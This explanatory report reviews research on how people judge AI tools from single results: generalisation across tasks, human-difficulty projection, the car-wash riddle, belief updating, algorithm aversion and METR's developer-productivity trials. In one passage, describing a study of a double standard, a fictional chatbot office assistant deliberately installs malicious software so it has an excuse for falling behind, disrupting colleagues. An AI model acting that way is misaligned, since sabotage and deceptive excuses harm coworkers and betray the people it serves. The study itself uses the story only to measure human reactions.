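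In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one question usually did not change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. People who saw a model answer a question about a television sitcom had little reason to revise their view of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore call the human generalisation function sparse. They then trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those in later rounds. As a result, one answer affects beliefs about another more often in the full dataset than it would among randomly chosen pairs.

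By this standard, Ruth's leap from a riddle about a car wash to "understands nothing" is unusual. But the survey participants judged one specific question at a time and were all paid the same $2.50, so leaving an estimate alone was also the easiest thing to do. Their situation was different from that of someone who has just watched a chatbot say something ridiculous and wants to tell their family about it.

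When people changed their estimates, they did so in fairly predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the model had answered the first question correctly were right 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. So people consider what the questions are about and connect different subjects. For example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would lower people's confidence in an answer about metabolism. It also predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would do little for confidence in a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer would lower it. That is a sensible way to judge a student, since one who can answer complex chemistry questions can be expected to know about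 colours.

The researchers next asked how well these beliefs matched what eight models could do. They used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and scored each model from 0 to 1. A model scored well if people would expect it to succeed on the questions it got right and fail on the ones it got wrong. For a user willing to hand over anything with at least a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. For a user who insisted on 99%, mistakes counted 99 times as much, so GPT-4 scored lowest and Alpaca highest.

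The reversal probably occurs because a more capable model gives more right answers, each of which may raise people's confidence in its other answers, including some that will be wrong. But it was tiny. With the 99% threshold, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca 0.392, and the calculation used only 500 sampled pairs of questions. People's general overconfidence is more striking than this small difference between models. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures how much people would doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. It was just under 40% for every model, which means people would have given those wrong answers a better-than-even chance of being right.

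These scores do not apply to the models of late 2026, which make far fewer mistakes on such questions. That improvement does not show that people have become better at predicting the remaining mistakes, and people now have fewer mistakes to learn from.

### Human difficulty as a guide to AI

Vafa and colleagues show that people generalise in patterns, but their data don't provide a simple rule that explains those patterns. Dreyfuss and Raux tested one possible rule, which they call human projection. They suggest that people treat tasks that are hard for humans as if they were hard for AI too.

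Their model has two parts. The first is that people sum up an agent's skill in a subject as a single level of ability and rank tasks by difficulty, much as examiners do. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The second is that people judge how hard a task is for AI partly by how hard it is for humans:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × human difficulty + (1 − *λ*) × AI difficulty

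If *λ* is 0, people see the AI's difficulties as they are. If it is 1, they see only their own.

ChatGPT's results on the 414 maths questions were well suited to testing whether people expect AI to struggle where humans do, because how hard a question was for humans did not predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. In December 2023, 911 people estimated ChatGPT's chances on a sample of the questions, and another 222 estimated the chances of a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its real score. But people gave it about 90% on the easiest questions and about 65% on the hardest, although it did equally well on both. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of humans who got a question wrong, estimates fell by about three points for ChatGPT and nearly seven for a person. People therefore saw ChatGPT as different from a person, but still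 expected it to do worse on the questions humans find hard.

A question's difficulty also affected how much ChatGPT's answer changed participants' confidence. The researchers showed some participants ChatGPT succeeding or failing on a very easy or very hard question, then asked again how confident they were that it could answer a different hard one. They estimated that success on a hard question raised confidence roughly 13 points more than success on an easy one, while failure on an easy question lowered it about five points more than failure on a hard one.

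A user who knows nothing else about an AI tool could reasonably start by assuming that tasks people find hard will be hard for it too. METR's time horizon depends on the fact that, over a wide enough range, software tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. But human difficulty did not predict AI performance on Dreyfuss and Raux's maths questions, and participants had no way to know that.

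In theory, someone who projects completely will always end up giving AI either everything or nothing. If it does well on the tasks they have given it, they conclude that its ability is high and hand over the rest. If it does badly, they take everything back, and they also stop learning about it because they no longer see any evidence that could change their mind.

Dreyfuss and Raux had people assign 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI and see the result each time. Humans got 78% of the easy problems right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants then chose who should do ten more of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to humans.

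Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and others as a "black box". Of those who met Morgan, 34% gave it every problem, compared with 15% for the black box. The groups had only 59 and 58 people, but an earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer gave every problem to the black box. The black-box description did not lead more people to the best choice there, apparently because many of them had misjudged which problems were hard for humans. The researchers stated the difficulty more clearly in the second round. Their result suggests that a friendly name, which most AI products have, can make a tool harder to understand.

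They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers, so when it goes wrong it usually gives a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks for the best brand of car seat might be told where in the car to fit one, or might be told about brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

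In *Human assessment of chatbot misunderstandings*, Raux (2024) showed 905 current or expectant parents three helpful answers from a chatbot called Dewey and then two unhelpful ones. For 451 of them, the unhelpful answers were ones that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings. The other 454 saw equally unhelpful answers that seemed stranger. Estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further in the second group, and trust fell 75% further. Raux had registered a prediction of this difference before the experiment began.

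At the end, parents could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles. Among those who didn't already know the website, 49% chose Dewey after the reasonable mistakes and 39% after the strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.4% of the first group and 0.9% of the second asked it a question. That last gap amounts to only about ten people, so the choice of link is better evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the strangeness of a mistake did not indicate how often Dewey was right, though the parents could not have known that. Strange mistakes are even safer in one way, because a parent who asks about car seats won't act on advice about baby food but might not notice a more plausible error.

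### When failing at something easy made little difference

If people assume that tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI, they should be especially put off by a tool that fails at a task humans find easy. Anthis and colleagues expected this, and tested it with 577 American adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams.

Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to larger ones with branches. Depending on their group, they saw it fail once, three times or five times, and its failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. They then saw new diagrams and said how much they would pay to use the tool on each. They would earn 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. Under the rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance of earning that money was worth.

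More failures lowered the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not significant and could easily be chance. But the results don't rule out a real difference of about three cents, which would be as large as the effect of going from one failure to three.

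Several features of the studies help reconcile this result with Dreyfuss and Raux's. Dreyfuss and Raux found a much weaker effect for failures than for successes, and Anthis and colleagues varied only where the failures fell. Dreyfuss and Raux also showed people a single answer and then asked about a hard question, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed ten answers, roughly in order of difficulty, so participants could see where the tool went wrong and had less need to guess.

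Two of the new diagrams were easy, four were of medium difficulty and two were hard. A participant who had noticed that the tool failed at easy diagrams should have bid less on the easy ones and more on the hard ones, and one who had seen the opposite pattern should have done the reverse. Those differences could largely cancel out when averaged over all the diagrams, so two groups that had learned opposite lessons might have had similar average bids. The overall average therefore can't show whether people ignored the pattern or learned it well.

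Bids may also measure beliefs imprecisely. A participant who cared only about the expected payment and bid 27 cents for a chance at 50 must have thought the tool had about a 54% chance of success, despite having just watched it succeed nine times in ten. A participant who had seen it succeed only five times in ten would have estimated 42%. Participants had to write their own requests in this part of the study, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the tool, and some probably disliked taking a risk.

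Anthis and colleagues did find a difference when they asked about beliefs more directly. Before and after the experiment, participants rated statements about AI in general, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Their ratings of AI's usefulness changed less favourably after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux would predict. The effect was small, and the researchers tested several outcomes. Participants may have thought less of AI as a whole after seeing it fail at something easy, without changing what they would pay for this particular tool.

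How closely people follow AI may also matter. Among those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, people who saw five failures on easy diagrams bid significantly less than people who saw five on hard ones. Those who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but in registering the parenting study, Raux had also predicted weaker effects among people familiar with AI. Someone who has often heard that chatbots can't count the letters in a word may no longer be surprised when a tool draws three boxes wrongly.

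Anthis and colleagues suggest distinguishing how closely a tool's pattern of failures matches users' expectations from how clearly users can see that pattern. On this view, people can get used to a very odd tool if they can learn where it fails. They propose testing this with failures that have no visible pattern, which they expect to put people off more than failures on easy tasks.

### From one AI system to the others

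People also generalise from one system to another. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, ran an experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on different tasks, such as making forecasts and sorting things into categories. When one algorithm performed badly, participants became less willing to use others that had nothing to do with it. The explanation that Richardson and colleagues favour is that the failure reduced people's confidence that humans and AI can work well together at all. (*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) looks instead at how beliefs carry over between tasks done by the same assistant.)

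People may generalise more from an AI's mistake than from a person's. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants in total, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. In these experiments, a mistake by one AI lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a mistake by one official lowered their opinion of other officials.

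Manoli and colleagues tested whether the same happens with bad behaviour. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts everyone else's work. In the other, it installs ordinary software and nothing goes wrong. People who read about the bad assistant thought worse of assistants of the same kind, about equally for humans and chatbots.

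In the second experiment, with 684 people, the story named the assistant Ezal and described it simply as a human or an AI. Participants then judged humans in general and AIs in general. The human Ezal's behaviour did not change what they thought of humanity, but the AI Ezal's behaviour made them think worse of all AIs, even though they judged the AI Ezal itself less harshly than the human one. The researchers call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as much alike.

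It may be partly reasonable to generalise more readily from one AI to others than from one person to others. Everyone has met thousands of people, so they learn almost nothing about humans from one more dishonest human assistant. Most participants knew far less about AI and had more to learn from a single case. AIs are also alike in ways that people are not. Millions of users may be talking to copies of the same model, and a fault in one copy is probably a fault in all of them. Even models from different companies can share a weakness. Most of the models that Wunderlich tested failed the car-wash question, so someone who saw one chatbot fail it and expected the next to fail too would usually have been right.

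That reasoning doesn't apply to unrelated systems or tasks. A chatbot's failure on a riddle is no evidence about software that reads X-rays. The stories in these experiments were also fictional, and an assistant sabotaging an office to avoid work is quite unlike the mistakes most users encounter. The experiments show how readily people form a view of "AI" from one example, but they can't show whether that view would last through a month of using several tools.

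### Shared skills and surface resemblance

Generalising from one task to another is justified when success on both depends on the same thing. But people tend to judge this by how similar the tasks look, or by whether one human skill would cover both. Vafa and colleagues give an example in which this fails. A model correctly worked out where Claire ended up playing after a series of position swaps in a football team. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer an almost identical question with the starting positions changed, but it got that one wrong. Their inference was natural, because any person who could answer the first question could answer the second. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such pairs occur.

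A model can also fail at tasks that look different for the same reason. The questions that Wu and colleagues modelled on the car-wash riddle cover many situations, but each contains a hidden impossibility. If a model failed several of them, that would be a good reason to check its advice wherever an unstated fact could make a plan pointless, as when a travel itinerary assumes a closed road is open, but not much reason to expect bad code.

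A user who can check an AI tool's results can find out whether success on one task predicts success on another. Suppose a bookkeeper tries a tool on 100 receipts, and it reads 80 totals correctly and assigns 80 correct tax categories. If both are right on 64 receipts, the category is right for 64 of the 80 with a correct total. That is 80%, the same as for receipts in general, so knowing that the total is correct doesn't help her predict whether the category is. If both are right on 78 receipts, the category is right for 78 of the 80 correct totals (97.5%) but only two of the 20 wrong ones (10%), so the total is a very useful signal. In that case, the tool may be getting both from the same reading of the receipt, so that a blurred photograph causes errors in both. The tool is 80% accurate on each task either way, so she can tell the difference only by checking both on the same receipts.

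People can trust an AI differently on different tasks when the tasks are easy to tell apart. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), an AI answered maths and trivia questions and gave confident wrong answers in only one of the two subjects. Participants ended up trusting it differently in each. The consultants with the brand case had no such obvious division to go by. GPT-4 missed a clue in the interview notes, and they would have had to find the clue themselves to know that GPT-4 had missed it.

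When there is no label, the next best option is to vary the task. The bookkeeper could try handwritten receipts, foreign currencies and a refund before trusting the tool with a whole year's accounts. If it handles all of them, she has good reason to expect it to handle similar receipts. She still has little reason to think it can advise a client on whether to register for tax, although an accountant who could give that advice would certainly be able to process the receipts.

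## How much weight single successes and failures get

A bookkeeper who thinks well of an AI tool and then sees it misread a receipt should think a little less of it, and probability theory gives a standard for how much less. In one large experiment, people usually did not change their estimates after a single result, and on average they changed them about half as much as the standard required. But in other experiments, people abandoned a good forecasting tool after seeing it make mistakes. Outside the laboratory, people also tend to remember and pass on unusual results.

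### How far one result should move a belief

The beta-binomial model treats a belief about a success rate as if it came from a number of past trials. If the belief is *p* and it carries the weight of *S* trials, then after *c* successes and *f* failures it should become:

new belief = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Suppose the bookkeeper thinks the tool reads 80% of receipts correctly, and her belief has the weight of ten trials. One failure should lower her estimate to 8/11, or about 73%, while one success should raise it to 9/11, or about 82%. The failure changes her estimate more because she expected a success, so a larger reaction to it isn't biased.

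| Weight of the 80% belief | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trials | 53% | 87% |
| 10 trials | 73% | 82% |
| 100 trials | 79% | 80% |

If she drops from 80% to 50% after one failure, she is giving all her earlier evidence the weight of fewer than two trials (about 1.7). That is a mistake if she has watched the tool read ten receipts, but reasonable if her 80% came from an advertisement. It could also be reasonable if the company has just replaced the model, because trials of the old model are weaker evidence about the new one.

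The formula assumes that the trials are alike and independent. Ten photographs of the same crumpled receipt are closer to one trial than to ten.

### Estimates that mostly stay put

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* compared 240 American adults with this standard. They worked with a simulated AI assistant scripted to be right 30% of the time when looking for grammar mistakes, 60% when planning one-day trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order. In each round they chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. This produced 7,200 estimates.

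Before each task, participants also said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used these replies to work out how much weight each person gave their starting belief, and so how far that belief should move. When someone's replies were inconsistent, the researchers either excluded that person or assumed a fixed weight, and the results were similar either way.

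People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. At that rate, the bookkeeper's estimate would fall from 80% to about 76% after a failure, instead of to 73%.

Participants also carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's began the next task 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems a little harsh, since participants were using one assistant and couldn't know that its accuracy had been set separately for each task. But once the researchers controlled for participants' impressions of the AI, its actual score on the previous task had no detectable effect on their starting estimate for the next one. Someone who had misjudged the AI on grammar therefore carried that misjudgement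 over to the travel plans.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the average of one half was closer to a mix of full updates and no updates than to everyone moving half as far as they should. Participants did not change their estimate at all after 67.3% of the rounds. When they did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the standard required.

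Participants were more likely to change their estimates the further the result was from what they had expected. If changes had occurred at random, with a third of estimates moving almost fully, the average movement would have been about a third of the standard. The actual average was half the standard, which suggests that people tended to respond when the standard called for a larger change.

Participants may have changed their minds without changing their estimates. They rated the AI and themselves after every one of 30 rounds, and some probably didn't bother to move a slider by three points. But looking only at the estimates that changed makes people seem more responsive to evidence than they were, because it leaves out the times they ignored it. Those who never moved their estimate ended each task about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy on average, compared with 21 points for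 everyone else.

### Abandoning a better forecaster

The best-known evidence that people react strongly to errors is older than modern chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money from their own forecasts or a statistical model's. In one, participants acted as a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

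In all four experiments that compared people who had and hadn't seen a model's forecasts, including its errors, those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. Most of those who saw the model and a human side by side saw the model do better. In another task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model, yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to choose it.

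Some loss of confidence was justified, because people had expected far too much. In the largest experiment, with 1,036 participants, those with no experience of the task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. People who had seen ten of its forecasts lowered their guess to about 15, which was still too high.

Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts still thought the model was better. They estimated that it would be wrong by 6.5 places on average and that they themselves would be wrong by 8.3. Yet they made the mistake of being less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Across the experiments, most people who had equal confidence in the model and the human chose the human.

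Dietvorst and colleagues ran that largest experiment as a repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. Research since then is mixed. Anthis and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economics questions, varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written the answers, and found no systematic preference for the human ones.

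These results count against the idea that people dislike algorithms in general, but Dietvorst and colleagues made a narrower claim. Their own participants had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw the model make mistakes. Some later experiments are a better challenge to their claim, because they suggest that blatant errors cause much of the loss of confidence, and that people avoid a person who has made one in much the same way.

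People can also react mildly to errors. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen a tool fail half the time still bid more than three-quarters as much to use it as people who had seen a single failure. They had no human forecaster to use instead, which may be why they didn't give up on the tool.

### Slow beliefs and sudden decisions

People can update slowly and still react sharply, because a small change in belief can reverse a decision. Suppose the bookkeeper uses the tool only while she thinks it is right at least 75% of the time. Under the standard, one failure lowers her estimate from 80% to 73%, so she stops using the tool. A colleague might think she has overreacted, although her estimate fell by only seven percentage points. If she updated at half the proper rate, her estimate would be 76% after the first failure, and she would stop after the second.

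A user who stops using the tool and goes back to reading receipts by hand sees no more of its successes. Without that evidence to correct it, an estimate that was slightly too low stays too low for months.

People's expectations also differed between the two kinds of experiment. Participants in the 2015 studies expected the statistical model to perform better than it could, and saw it miss repeatedly. In the AI experiment, many results were roughly what people expected, and they left the slider where it was. Neither explanation accounts for the people who thought the model was more accurate than they were and bet on themselves anyway. They seem to have wanted more than a slightly better chance of winning before handing over the decision.

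### What people remember

The standard applies to results as they come in. A user who forms an opinion months later has to rely on memory and will have forgotten some of the results.

Suppose the bookkeeper uses a chatbot 100 times in a year, and it does well 90 times. In December she remembers half of the ten failures but only one in 18 of the successes. She can recall five of each, so she tells a friend that it works about half the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how the availability heuristic could lead someone to underestimate the success rate by 40 percentage points, even if she judged every result fairly at the time.

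People probably remember a result longer if it surprises them or if they have a personal stake in it. Someone who sees a chatbot invent a court ruling may forget it the same day if they were only curious about the law, but will probably remember it for years if they were meeting a client in ten minutes. The two errors are equally good evidence of how often the chatbot invents rulings, though the second is better evidence of how much harm such an error can do.

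People also tend to give more weight to recent results. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people judging a series of evidence gave disproportionate weight to the latest item. This is partly sensible with AI, because the latest result may come from a newer model, but it is a mistake when the tool hasn't changed and the user has just had a few unlucky results.

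A result also circulates for longer if it fits in a screenshot. Anyone can see within seconds what is wrong with advice to walk to a car wash. An accountant might need a page to explain what is wrong with an answer about how to tax a second home, so that error is less likely to spread, even though it could cost somebody a lot more.

### Two failures that spread

In 2024, people shared screenshots of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, saying that "strawberry" contains two *r*s. Language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so they don't usually receive letters individually. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, could work through the word letter by letter, and the company showed it counting correctly that September.

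The failure was good evidence that GPT-4o could be confidently wrong about spelling, which matters to someone writing crossword clues, but poor evidence about how well it could summarise a report, which doesn't require counting letters. GPT-4o made the letter-counting example famous, and Anthis and colleagues still list it in 2026 as a standard example of uneven ability.

Researchers have tested the car-wash question much more carefully. Most of the models Wunderlich tested answered "walk". *The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigated why. It measured the probability seven models assigned to "walk" and "drive" as the final answer, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. It compared the results with those for questions about going to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense.

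Six of the seven models preferred walking on all six wordings of the car-wash question at 100 metres. Hiding or contradicting the distance pushed every model towards driving, so the short distance explained much of the preference for walking. Compared with the coffee shop, the car wash made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount at every distance, but not by enough to outweigh a short distance.

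The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings. In Wunderlich's test, the same model had given the right answer only once in ten attempts. The two tests differed in distance, wording and how they obtained an answer, and any of these differences might explain the contrast. Someone who had seen only one test would have badly mispredicted the result of the other.

Instructions can matter just as much. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a question using STAR, a short set of instructions for reasoning in steps. With those instructions alone, the model answered correctly 20 times out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a repeat. When the researchers put the same instructions inside two versions of a longer prompt written for a real product, it answered correctly 0 and 6 times out of 20. A user of that product could have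 asked the question many times without learning that the model could answer it.

Newer models have done somewhat better, but the failure persists. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 12 chose to drive and 22 to walk. In another Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.7 chose to walk, then identified the catch while explaining its choice and concluded that the user must drive. On similar trick questions that Wu and colleagues wrote, GPT-5.5 avoided the trap 45.5% of the time, somewhat less often than Opus 4.7.

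Later successes on the original question are hard to interpret because the answer is now widely available online. In one of Opper's reruns, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which can search the web, chose correctly and cited accounts of the car-wash test. A correct answer today may come from better reasoning or from published accounts of the question.

The car-wash tests show that many models, including some of the best available in early 2026, could miss an obvious requirement when a number in the question suggested a different answer. They don't support some of the conclusions people drew. *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot*, an article on the motoring website MotorBiscuit, connected the failure with the claim that machines won't take people's jobs entirely. That may turn out to be true, but a question about how to travel 50 metres tests very little of what most jobs involve.

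### Successes in the first person

The same questions apply to stories of astonishing success. Mollick's account of building an online shop is better documented than most, because he named the tool, the model and the time it took, and described the faults he found. His experiment showed that the tool could build and launch a shop. He had asked for the shop to make money, but because he removed the sales link, the experiment did not show whether it would have.

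Mollick also made the request only once, which doesn't show how often the site would work. Few people would repeat it, since each attempt takes over an hour. Viral failures are much quicker to check. Wunderlich could run the car-wash question 530 times, whereas running Mollick's request that often would take the agent about 650 hours.

In an April 2026 post, Karpathy claimed that the newest agents finish days or weeks of programming work, and gave the example of OpenAI's Codex restructuring an entire codebase in an hour. He is an expert who can presumably tell good code from bad, but he didn't report how many jobs he had tried, how many had failed, or how much help the agents needed.

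METR's time horizon measurements support the view that agents can do long jobs. But when OpenAI counted failures as well as successes, it found that its agents had completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take its staff two to four hours. A researcher there could truthfully describe a spectacular success every week even if the agents failed more often than they succeeded.

### What sharing leaves out

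People rarely post about routine successes, such as a chatbot correctly converting a recipe to metric. Suppose a chatbot handles 10,000 requests and gets 95% of them right. If users post about one in 100 of the failures and one in 9,500 of the successes, five of the six posts will show failures.

The number of posts is also a poor guide to progress. If the failure rate falls from 5% to 1% while the number of requests grows fivefold, the number of failures stays the same. A reader who sees as many silly answers this year as last might conclude that nothing has improved, although the chatbot is now wrong a fifth as often.

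Enthusiasts' feeds have the opposite bias, toward successes. Programmers who follow other programmers see posts about agents finishing a week's work overnight, and fewer about agents that spent three hours breaking a test. In both kinds of feed, the posts can be honest and still give the wrong impression of what usually happens.

Repetition makes this worse, because someone who sees the car-wash clip from 20 friends may count one result as 20 separate failures. Under the formula, that would lower an 80% belief with the weight of ten trials to 27%, when it should only fall to 73%. Even 73% may be too low, since the person who posted the clip chose it because it showed a failure.

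### Why progress can look sudden

Platformer's journalist got a good website after years of failed attempts, so AI seemed to have gone from useless to impressive in a single step. Steady improvement can look like a sudden jump when a job has many parts and the result is worthless unless they all work.

Suppose building a website takes 20 steps, and each model in a series makes half as many errors per step as the one before. For simplicity, assume that one uncorrected error ruins the site.

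| Model | Errors per step | Chance of a working site |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1% |
| Second | 10% | 12% |
| Third | 5% | 36% |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 60% |
| Fifth | 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate halves with each model, but a person who makes one attempt with each will probably see three failures followed by a success. For somebody who tried the first model and then waited for the fourth, the chance of success would rise from almost zero to more than half. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so the actual figures would differ.

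Progress may still have been fast, and some impressions of a jump may be correct. The fairly steady rise in METR's time horizon is a series of doublings, which now come faster than they used to. The journalist was right that something important had changed, but their experience couldn't show how much of the change had happened that week and how much had built up while every attempt was still failing.

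### When one result deserves more weight

People are sometimes right to be impressed by a single success, because one result can refute a strong enough claim. If somebody holds that AI cannot write a working program at all, one verified program proves them wrong, no matter how many failures came first.

The beta-binomial formula shows how much a single success should change a sceptic's estimate. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI a 1% chance of completing a certain kind of program, and gives that estimate the weight of ten trials. If the AI then succeeds once, the estimate should rise to 10%. The success disproves the claim that the AI can't do the task, but it is still reasonable to think that it usually fails. Further successes would soon make that doubtful too.

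How much a success proves depends on how easily it could have happened by luck. A model that guesses at random between walking and driving will be right half the time. Wunderlich found that two of Perplexity's models chose driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. The answer was correct, but the same reasoning would also favor driving to a coffee shop. A long program that passes tests the model had no access to is far harder to produce by luck. Before counting it as the AI's success, a user would still need to check that nobody fixed the code and that the model didn't copy a finished solution.

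A single failure can refute a strong claim. One wrong answer to the car-wash question disproves the claim that AI never misses what is obvious to a person, but it doesn't establish that a model is incapable of answering correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0% to 100% on the question when given different instructions. The evidence that a model can't do something is stronger when many people have tried hard, with good tools and varied wording, and all failed.

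Daniel's working shop is therefore enough to reject the claim that AI can't build a website without a programmer. To support his claim that AI can do a professional's job, he would need to know how often it succeeds at the tasks that make up that job. Ruth's recording is enough to reject the claim that ChatGPT's voice mode could be trusted with any simple question, but her view that AI "understands nothing" would have to be consistent with Daniel's shop.

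## How accurately experienced users judge benefits and progress

Ruth and Daniel each formed an opinion from one session. A programmer who has worked with AI for hundreds of hours has seen many more successes and failures, and might expect to judge it better. In the best test of this so far, experienced programmers thought AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%. Newer tools probably do save programmers time, but it has become harder to measure how much because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

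### A trial with 16 programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took about two hours on average.

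Before each job, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Developers noted how long they spent on each job, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

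Becker and colleagues fixed the list of jobs before the coin toss because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one job into several. A count of lines or finished jobs might therefore rise even if nobody had saved any time. They measured the effect as the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus 1. For example, if the average is 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, the effect is +19%.

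| Estimate | Change in working time | A 100-minute job would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the jobs | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The measured slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%. Even at the lower end, the developers believed the tools had saved them substantial time when the work had actually taken slightly longer.

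The developers' forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with how long the jobs took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. A developer who has just spent two hours on a job with an AI tool has to imagine how long it would have taken without one, because nobody does the same job both ways. More practice with AI doesn't teach developers how long jobs take without it. If anything, people who stop working without AI lose their sense of this.

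The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing requests, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said using AI took less effort, and work that feels easier can seem quicker.

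Becker and colleagues warn against treating the 19% slowdown as proof that AI slows programmers down in general, as sceptics often do. They examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' overoptimism about AI, the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. Developers were slowed down more on tasks they knew especially well. The same tools could have saved a lot of time for someone writing a small program from scratch or working on unfamiliar code.

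Inexperience with AI doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but previous users slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The speeds were measured with models that programmers have since replaced. The 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what happened may be a more lasting finding, though it comes from only 16 people.

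### What changed with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
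| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates point to a saving, but neither rules out a small loss. (*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged. METR's own figures show a swing of 37 points.)

METR thinks the real saving was probably larger than its estimates, because the developers and jobs that benefited most from AI were the most likely to be missing. More developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their jobs without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some too. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any job that AI could finish in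 two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the jobs that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

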